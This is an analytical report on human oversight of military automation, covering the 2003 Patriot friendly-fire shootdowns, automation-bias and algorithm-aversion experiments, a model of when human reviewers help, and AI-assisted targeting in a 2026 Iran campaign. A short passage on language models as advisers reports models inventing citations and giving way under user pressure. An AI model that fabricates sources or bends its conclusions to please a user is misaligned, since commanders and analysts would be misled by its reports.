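Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery queried the contact by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which hit the second Tornado and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

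The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software recognised missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq actually had.

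Other safeguards had failed as well:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the whole mission.
- The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it didn't have the codes for a simpler mode that every coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
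- The route home took no account of where the Patriots were.

It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. The crew could have waited briefly if it had a minute, but with less than ten seconds it would have risked its life by waiting.

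The crew's training discouraged waiting by teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats, but not false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It also found that they had not been negligent.

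Accounts also differ on whether the crew or the system started the engagement. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, but Bertuccelli reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. For a crew trained to accept the computer's label, the mode may have made little difference. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode is selected.

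### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 in preparation for firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired first. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that his anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. This time a person made the identification error, although he had good reason to fire because the battery was threatening him.

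After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, but it found a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

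The commanders meant the launcher setting to prevent a second shootdown, but it helped to cause one. In Sheridan's terms, they had tried to turn a level 6 machine into a level 5 one by using the setting as the approval. However, "ready" also kept its ordinary meaning, and the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

In US Central Command's slightly different version, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and a second battery made the same mistake seconds later. In either version, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it must have seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

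An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was being unfair and judging with hindsight. The Air Force, which had overall control of the batteries, then stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them at areas Patriot was defending.

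### What the 18% means

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. So 18% were fratricides, the military's word for attacks on one's own side. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain. Assuming the engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

The figure also combines two tasks, recognising ballistic missiles and recognising anti-radiation missiles. The system reported a ballistic missile in ten of the engagements and was right in nine. It reported an anti-radiation missile once and was wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but the war offers no evidence that Patriot could recognise anti-radiation missiles.

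A pilot would want to know the risk per flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,500. The panel calculated that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile and that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone. With nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could have made only one mistake in the entire war and still gotten 90% of its engagements right.

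Whether 82% was good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as in the firing rule. It is too low for a crew that needs to be 90% sure. But commanders feared chemical warheads, and a crew defending thousands of troops against those might reasonably fire when only 10% sure. The stronger criticism is that some of the errors were easy to prevent. Loading the missing codes or narrowing the missile criteria would have protected friendly aircraft without delaying a shot at a ballistic missile.

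### Hawley and the Defense Science Board

The panel judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The panel blamed the fratricides on three shortfalls. IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel wanted better IFF, safe corridors for returning jets, and more operator control.

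Hawley's team agreed about operator control, but blamed decisions the Army had made years earlier. The Army had automated functions without working out what tasks would be left for the crews, or whether the crews could do them. It had ignored faults that tests revealed, drilled its crews in routines, and put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

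The two accounts fit different accidents. The British inquiry found that a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, which supports the panel's first point. IFF would probably have done less for the F/A-18, because the system was responding to a false missile track. A tactical director who understood what his order would do, or a console that separated "prepare" from "fire", would have helped more.

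They differ most on whether the remedy can work. The panel expected changes to software, displays and training to give operators effective control. By 2017, Hawley had become more pessimistic. He no longer knew what adequate training for this role would look like, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He gets some support from the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, in which errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". However, the crews were poorly trained, so the test can't show that well-trained ones would fail too.

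Neither wanted to abolish automatic mode. Hawley thinks that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and that operators can also do harm by trusting a machine too little. The sensible policy is to choose the mode according to what is in the air. Automatic fire makes sense when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

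### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy has worked with similar automation for as long as the Army, but organised its people differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the Army's handling of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's handling of Aegis as biased towards the human. They trace the contrast to training, doctrine and procedures, since an organisation can use much the same technology in very different ways. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking, has its own experimental literature.)

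An Aegis captain has a team in the ship's combat information centre, where one person can question another's reading, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had two people in a van. The Army evidently saw the advantage of a team, because it later tested a similar centre at Patriot battalion headquarters. Hawley thought this might give crews a better picture of the airspace, but said the Army would first have to show that a larger team could decide in time.

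The two arrangements can fail in opposite ways. The Patriot crews accepted false information from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes misreported accurate information from Aegis, and a larger team meant more people could repeat the mistake. The death tolls don't show that the Army's arrangement was safer. The Vincennes killed far more people than the Patriots did, but it shot down an airliner, which carries more people than a fighter. A fair comparison would also need the number of Aegis engagements and near misses, which nobody has published.

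The Gettysburg's watch team worked in an organisation that prized human judgement, yet it trusted faulty equipment out of what investigators called "expectation and false belief", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to The War Zone, and started 15 training initiatives.

A bigger team, like any extra check, helps mainly if it brings in separate information. With a working data link to headquarters, the Patriot crew in Kuwait might have learned that a British jet was due home.

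### Systems that learn from data

Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, whereas newer systems often learn to classify objects from examples. The lessons from Patriot that apply most easily to these newer systems are those about people, because operators get bored, lose practice and come to trust whatever usually works, regardless of how the software classifies objects. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly as the software gets better.

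Faults are harder to find in a neural network. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, see that they were too broad and recommend a change. A neural network has no such list of criteria. Its engineers can measure how often it mistakes a descending jet for a missile and retrain it, but they often can't say exactly which features misled it, and an operator in a van is even less likely to know.

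Learned systems may be better at the ambiguous cases that defeated Patriot's rules, because they can weigh many weak clues together. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues left planning and unfamiliar problems to people almost by definition, because decades of AI research had failed to automate them. That division of work no longer holds. A current model wouldn't tire after half an hour, so it could also take over some of the monitoring that people do badly. But it could use only the data that reached it, as on the Gettysburg, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link of its own.

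*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness, opacity and weakness against deception are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's missile criteria fit that argument well, but the standby order doesn't, because commanders used it to change how people controlled Patriot in the middle of a war, and so created a way for it to fail that its designers had not built in.

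Software that uses machine learning makes such changes more frequent. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it more closely. That takes months, and it only works if the system keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. If engineers retrain a classifier overnight, it may make fewer but different mistakes the next day, and a crew that has learned the old version's weaknesses will be watching for the wrong things.

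## Accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation

A crew that no longer knows its software's weaknesses can follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Psychologists have studied both mistakes since the 1990s, at first mainly in cockpits and hospitals. More recently, several teams have run similar studies in military scenarios with online volunteers, cadets and serving personnel, and their results are not all consistent.

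### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag. For example, an analyst who checks every box the software has drawn on an image may feel thorough but still miss a shepherd the software did not mark.

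In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had working gauges, and some also had a computer that monitored the gauges for them. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of those events.

A machine's advice can also weaken the checks people make on each other. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received automated cues, some of which were wrong. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists and talked less before deciding.

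Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example, saying that the crew overruled Aegis after it had identified the airliner as civilian. That overstates what Aegis did, since the crew were responsible for identifying the aircraft.

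### When a reviewer helps

A simple model shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a machine makes a recommendation and a person accepts or overrides it. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the person corrects, and o the share of correct recommendations that the person wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

In an example with invented numbers, a machine errs 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the machine's good advice, the final error rate is 3.95%, which is better than the machine alone. If the reviewer overrides 3% of the good advice, the rate rises to 5.85%, which is worse than the machine alone.

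The person lowers the error rate only when the errors corrected outnumber the errors added, which means

d/o > (1 − e)/e

When the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a good one. The required ratio rises sharply as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Most good advice that a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors can override and still help |
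|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

Reviewers who are told to be more sceptical will override more good advice as well as more bad, so scepticism alone doesn't solve this. To raise d without raising o, the reviewer needs something that separates good advice from bad, such as a second sensor or a phone call to air traffic control. d may also depend on how accurate the machine is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. So the reviewer of a better machine may have to meet a harder standard with less practice.

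The model gives all errors equal weight, which a commander shouldn't do. Suppose every recommendation is to strike, the reviewer can only veto, and a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a missed target. Out of 100 recommendations, the reviewer who overrides 3% of good advice stops two wrongful strikes and blocks 2.85 good ones. The error rate rises, but if the lesser error counts as one unit of harm, the vetoes prevent 18 units and cause fewer than three. If the recommendations are instead to fire at incoming missiles, and letting a missile through is nine times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the same vetoes prevent two units of harm and cause about 26. A human veto can therefore reduce harm over a town and increase it on a ship under missile attack, even with the same software and an equally skilled reviewer.

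### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

To use the model, a force would need to know d and o for its own people. The closest thing to a measurement comes from an aircraft identification task that Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail.

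After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then made a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The other rounds had no adviser, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

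People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI switched to follow an algorithm 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people with some knowledge of AI know enough to be impressed by it but too little to know where it fails. People who got every practice round wrong switched to an algorithm's answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

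Switching to the adviser's answer does not necessarily show bias, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser described as extensively trained. The nine-country results therefore show what makes people open to advice, but they are much weaker evidence of what a competent operator would do.

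Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. When an algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

The gap between the cadets and the civilians may be larger than it looks, because people can only abandon a right answer if they had one. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were right about as often, cadets who started with a right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about one time in nine, and civilians about one time in three.

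The cause is harder to establish. The cadets had military training and knew more about AI, but they also took the survey three years later, when everyone had seen more of AI, and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. Kahn and colleagues think the training helped but accept that they can't prove it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The cadets' rate was calculated from 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was included, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, saw the algorithm agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected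 good advice.

### Trainee officers and serving personnel

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each officer watched 12 short film clips in which a stranger approached, and could fire by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, labels like those of image recognition software named the objects on screen, and some of those labels were wrong.

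Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference, even though the trainees needed help. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the clearer footage imply that the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only 29% when it was a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera and that a correct label did not reliably stop them.

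The trainees knew the labels could be wrong, which may explain why they ignored them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect, though it does rule out a very strong one. Within its margin of error, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by half.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points towards aversion to machine recommendations. It used a replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. He reports no evidence of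 automation bias, and complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp machine recommendations so often that it is becoming conventional wisdom without much testing.

That is a fair complaint, but the experiment only compares trust in software with trust in officers. Suppose participants approved 90% of the strikes that officers recommended and 80% of those that software recommended, when only 60% of each deserved approval. They would count as averse to software by this measure and still approve far too many strikes on its advice. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

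Other military research measures attitudes instead of decisions. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studies what makes US service members trust AI in strategic decisions. Such trust affects whether a force adopts a system, but an officer who says he distrusts AI may still approve its recommendation at the end of a long shift.

### From experiments to trained crews

The cadets' results suggest that studies of online volunteers exaggerate how easily wrong advice would mislead soldiers. But some features of these experiments would make them understate the risk. In the aircraft task, participants had to answer before seeing any advice, so they had a view of their own to defend, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the software's label first. Participants also received wrong advice often, while a crew with good software may go months without an error and come to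 expect none.

Real crews have colleagues, and they can often ask for more information or wait. They are also tired, sometimes frightened, and responsible for what happens. Some of these differences would raise the error rate and others would lower it, so the cadets' 8.3% can't be applied to a Patriot crew. In real crews too, people who can do the task themselves are probably harder to mislead, which is an argument for keeping operators in practice at identifying targets without the software.

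In October 2025, British and American researchers asked medics to choose which simulated casualties to treat first, and then whether they would delegate to another "medic" that was really an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. The AI's priorities matched the participant's in some cases and not in others. If people turn out to delegate more readily to a system that shares their values, that would be reasonable for a choice with no correct answer, but risky if those shared values also made them trust its reading of a radar track.

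### What explanations change

Explanations meant to help people tell good advice from bad often make all advice more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a small study in which people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT was wrong on 13 occasions, and in nine of them the person's final answer agreed with it. Asking it follow-up questions did not make people more accurate. One participant said they would rely on ChatGPT more if it explained more. In a later controlled experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

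*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar among people checking facts. When the model was wrong, people were significantly less accurate if they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning than if they had no help. An effect of that size would lower a person's accuracy from 75% to about 58%. Seeing evidence without a verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy.

These results complicate the Israeli finding that more detailed information closed the gap between trust in software and trust in officers. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, and it may have been. But the detail also made people more willing to accept the software's targets, which is an improvement only if the targets were good. To find out whether the detail improved people's judgment, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations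 and see whether approvals fell.

More explanation may also fail to help people use a machine's advice better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice, and some also got a language model's analysis of that advice. The analysis did not significantly change how accurate their predictions were, or how often they followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

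Designers also have to decide how much to show. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details of every missile and mission. The other summarised them in a graphic, and an algorithm narrowed down the options. Military users found that the first was too much work and that the second left out information they needed to understand the problem. The fact-checking results suggest a compromise in which the display shows only the most important evidence and withholds the machine's verdict until the operator has formed a view. This takes time, so it suits a planned strike better than defence against an incoming missile.

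### What confidence scores change

People were more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested. In the nine-country study, this description raised the rate of switching to an algorithm's answer by only about two percentage points. The effect was larger among the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference to them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, meaning trust that matches how reliable the adviser is.

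In practice, it is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in the experiment the label was uninformative because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random. People who respond to stated confidence benefit when it is accurate but are misled when it isn't. The experimental US Air Force system that reported 90% confidence while being right 25% of the time would presumably have misled the cadets more than people who ignore such labels.

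An accurate confidence score can help a reviewer choose which recommendations to check, as well as how far to trust them. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong five times in 100, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but overrides 3% of its good advice. Suppose the software marks ten of its 100 recommendations as doubtful, and those ten include three of the five errors. If the reviewer examines only those ten and accepts the rest, the final error rate is 4.01%, compared with 5% with no review and 5.85% when the same person reviews everything.

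But no one checks the other 90 recommendations, two of which are wrong. If those two errors would kill civilians, the reduction in checking does not justify the risk. A force using this method would also need to keep testing a sample of the confident recommendations, because a change in the weather or the enemy's camouflage can shift errors from the doubtful group to the confident one.

### Time pressure and workload

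In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, the engineer Mary Cummings argued that people tend to stop looking for contradictory evidence once a computer offers an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, agrees about the effect of time pressure and warns that a person placed at the end of a largely automated process may have no real influence on the decision.

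The aircraft experiments can't isolate the effect of time pressure. People switched to the algorithm's answer more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with completely hidden features and always came last. People may have deferred more because they were rushed, couldn't see the aircraft properly or were tired of the game.

The evidence on workload is clearer. Cummings and a colleague had operators supervise 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in a simulation of a future system that could redirect them in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft. The missiles flew themselves, so planning and supervising alone were enough to overload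 the operators.

The experiment did not test whether people accepted bad advice, and a better display would change the figure of 16. But it suggests that commanders should worry about how many decisions one person oversees, as well as how many seconds that person has for each one. None of these experiments reproduces the pace of a campaign like the one in which US forces struck the school in Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports critics' warning to a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

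### Language models as advisers

Most of these experiments used short labels as advice, such as "enemy aircraft". The US military now widely uses language models, which give advice in paragraphs. The Pentagon uses Claude in Maven, and in August 2026 it added a version of ChatGPT for planning and logistics, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*.

The same article describes a 2025 test of an AI planning system at Nellis Air Force Base that shows why commanders want such help. The system produced plans in under a minute, and 97% were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and an operator called the result an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. But if only 3% of the machine's plans are unworkable, a reviewer must be more than 32 times as likely to reject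 a bad plan as a good one to raise the share that work. Planners whose own plans fail half the time may struggle to do that, unless they have information about the mission that the machine lacks.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) offers an encouraging comparison from medicine. In the study, 46 physicians gave 736 answers about medical cases, first alone and then with a language model. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the model. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one, or about 109 to 22. The machine was the corrector here, so in the terms of the model above, e was 29%, d about 51% and o about 4%. Those are good results for a corrector, partly because the doctors made many errors that could be corrected. But the study measures how much a language model improves a doctor's decisions, and a commander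 who has to approve a machine's targets needs to know how much a person improves the machine's.

A fluent summary can hide gaps in the evidence. In the Airwars story about Christo, the analyst knew that the words "launching soon" came from an automatic translation that nobody had checked. A language model might write that "an intercepted message indicates an imminent launch", which reads better but leaves out the only reason for doubt. One researcher told Defense One (2026) that text from these models "washes away signals about who the author is", removing context that analysts use to judge a report. The article also cites Wharton research that found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results.

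*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that reliance is also harder to measure when the advice is prose. An operator either follows a label or doesn't, but an officer who reads a two-page summary may reject its recommendation and still believe a false detail in it, and nobody will record that as an error.

A language model may also guess when it could decline to answer. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article under a real author's name. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 24 of the remaining 40 and declines to answer the others, so 29% of its answers are false. The other guesses wrongly on only two and declines to answer the rest, so about 3% of its answers are false. A staff officer might notice little difference in tone between them.

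A model that searches the intelligence files should guess less than one that answers from memory, but it might still change its answer when a user presses it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) proposes testing separately whether a model reaches the right conclusion and whether it keeps that conclusion under pressure, since a model can be good at the first and poor at the second. A commander who wants a target and keeps rephrasing the question is applying that kind of pressure, perhaps without meaning to.

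Checking cited sources helps verify the claims a summary makes. When the doctors judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, the answer was significantly more likely to be correct. But checking sources doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out, which is the language model's version of an omission error. To find omissions, someone has to read some of the original reports, and reading a random sample takes less time than reading them all. But if 2% of summaries drop a vital caveat, a team that compares 50 of them with the originals still has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

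## Approving targets at high speed and in large numbers

A reviewer with hundreds of targets to approve has little time to read the reports behind each summary. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. One was a primary school in the southern city of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Much of the argument about AI-assisted targeting since then has been about how the school got onto the target list and why nobody removed it.

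### From data to a list of targets

The US military planned these strikes with Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. In outline, a system like this brings together information about a place from different sources, such as a satellite image, an intercepted call and an old intelligence record. It then compares the place with the commander's priorities, ranks it against other places and suggests a weapon.

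A place can get onto the target list in two ways. Image recognition software may detect something new, such as a missile launcher in recent drone video, or a database may already record the place as an enemy facility. The Minab school was on the list because of a database entry. The 60% accuracy figure that Air Force Times cited in its article on the strike measures how well Maven identifies objects, so it has little to do with what went wrong there.

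People are supposed to check the list before anyone fires. The table gives the usual division of work in simplified form.

| Who checks | What they have to establish | What they mostly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | What the place is and who uses it | Reports and existing records |
| Imagery specialist | Whether the place still looks like that | Satellite and drone images |
| Civilian-harm specialist | Who lives, works or studies there, and whether a less risky attack would do | Maps, local information and images |
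| Targeteer (a planner who matches weapons to targets) | Whether a strike would serve the operation, and with what weapon | The analyst's classification |
| Lawyer | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable | The classification and a casualty estimate |
| Commander | Whether to strike, and when | A summary of all of this |

Only the first three are likely to discover that a barracks has become a school. A lawyer who reads that a target is a naval facility will probably reach the right legal conclusion for a naval facility, but may not learn that the description is out of date. Six people can therefore approve a target when only one of them has checked what it is. If that person used an outdated record, the other five approvals add almost no protection against the mistake.

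US doctrine includes a procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation.

### How many minutes each check gets

The time available for a review is the total working time of the reviewers divided by the number of reviews:

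minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes available) / (targets × reviews per target)

If a headquarters has 20 reviewers working for 24 hours, it has 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes of review time. If two reviewers must review each target, a list of 100 targets needs 200 reviews and leaves 144 minutes per review, while a list of 1,000 needs 2,000 reviews and leaves about 14 minutes per review.

The same number of reviewers, 20, can be compared with the number of targets US forces reportedly struck in Iran, which was over 1,000 on the first day of the campaign, 2,000 in the first 96 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

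| Pace | Targets per day | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed slower campaign | 100 | 144 |
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 342 | 42 |
| Average over the first 96 hours | 500 | 29 |
| First day | 1,000 | 14 |

The 20 reviewers are an assumption, since nobody has published how many people checked the real list. The number is generous in one respect, because keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 40 people working 12-hour shifts. With 200 reviewers on duty, 1,000 targets would get 144 minutes per review again. But armed forces buy targeting software partly to avoid needing those people. A corps that uses 20 people for work that once took 2,000 also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

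Planners choose most opening targets before a war begins, so they don't have to review all of the first day's targets in a day. If 20 reviewers had two weeks to go through 1,000 targets, each review could last more than three hours. The time between the order and the attack therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault on Iran came in the final days of February and shortened the time for finalising targets.

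A longer list also needs more accurate checks to keep the number of wrongly approved targets from rising. Suppose one record in 500 describes a civilian building as a military one. A list of 100 targets then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such building, and contains 0.2 on average. A list of 1,000 has about an 86% chance and contains two on average. If reviewers of the short list catch half of these errors, they let through 0.1 wrong targets on average. To match that, reviewers of the long list would have to catch 95% of the errors, with a tenth of the time for each target if total review time stays the same.

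Speed has military value. US planners wanted targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Destroying a missile launcher on the first morning may save the people the launcher would have hit that afternoon. A commander could reasonably accept shorter reviews for such targets. There is less reason to shorten the review of a building that has been in a database for years, because it will still be there the next day.

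### How a school became a target

The school in Minab, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land once occupied by a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2026) places it on the edge of an IRGC compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also easy to find online, where it had a website and had been present for years, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by the Business Standard.

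The US military's main target database, MIDB, still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule.

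Old pictures may have hidden the mistake. The New York Times reported in June that the targeting staff relied on satellite pictures that were seven years old and did not show the school. Commercial images appear to conflict with this, because they show that the walls and football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the officials' pictures were older than reported, or they showed the building but nobody recognised it as a school. A rule requiring recent pictures would solve only the first problem.

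Planners prioritised IRGC naval sites because Iran could use them to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, near Minab. The school, still under its old classification, went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such a list and check that each target fitted the aims of the operation. Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike?*, which summarises Bloomberg's report of September 2026.

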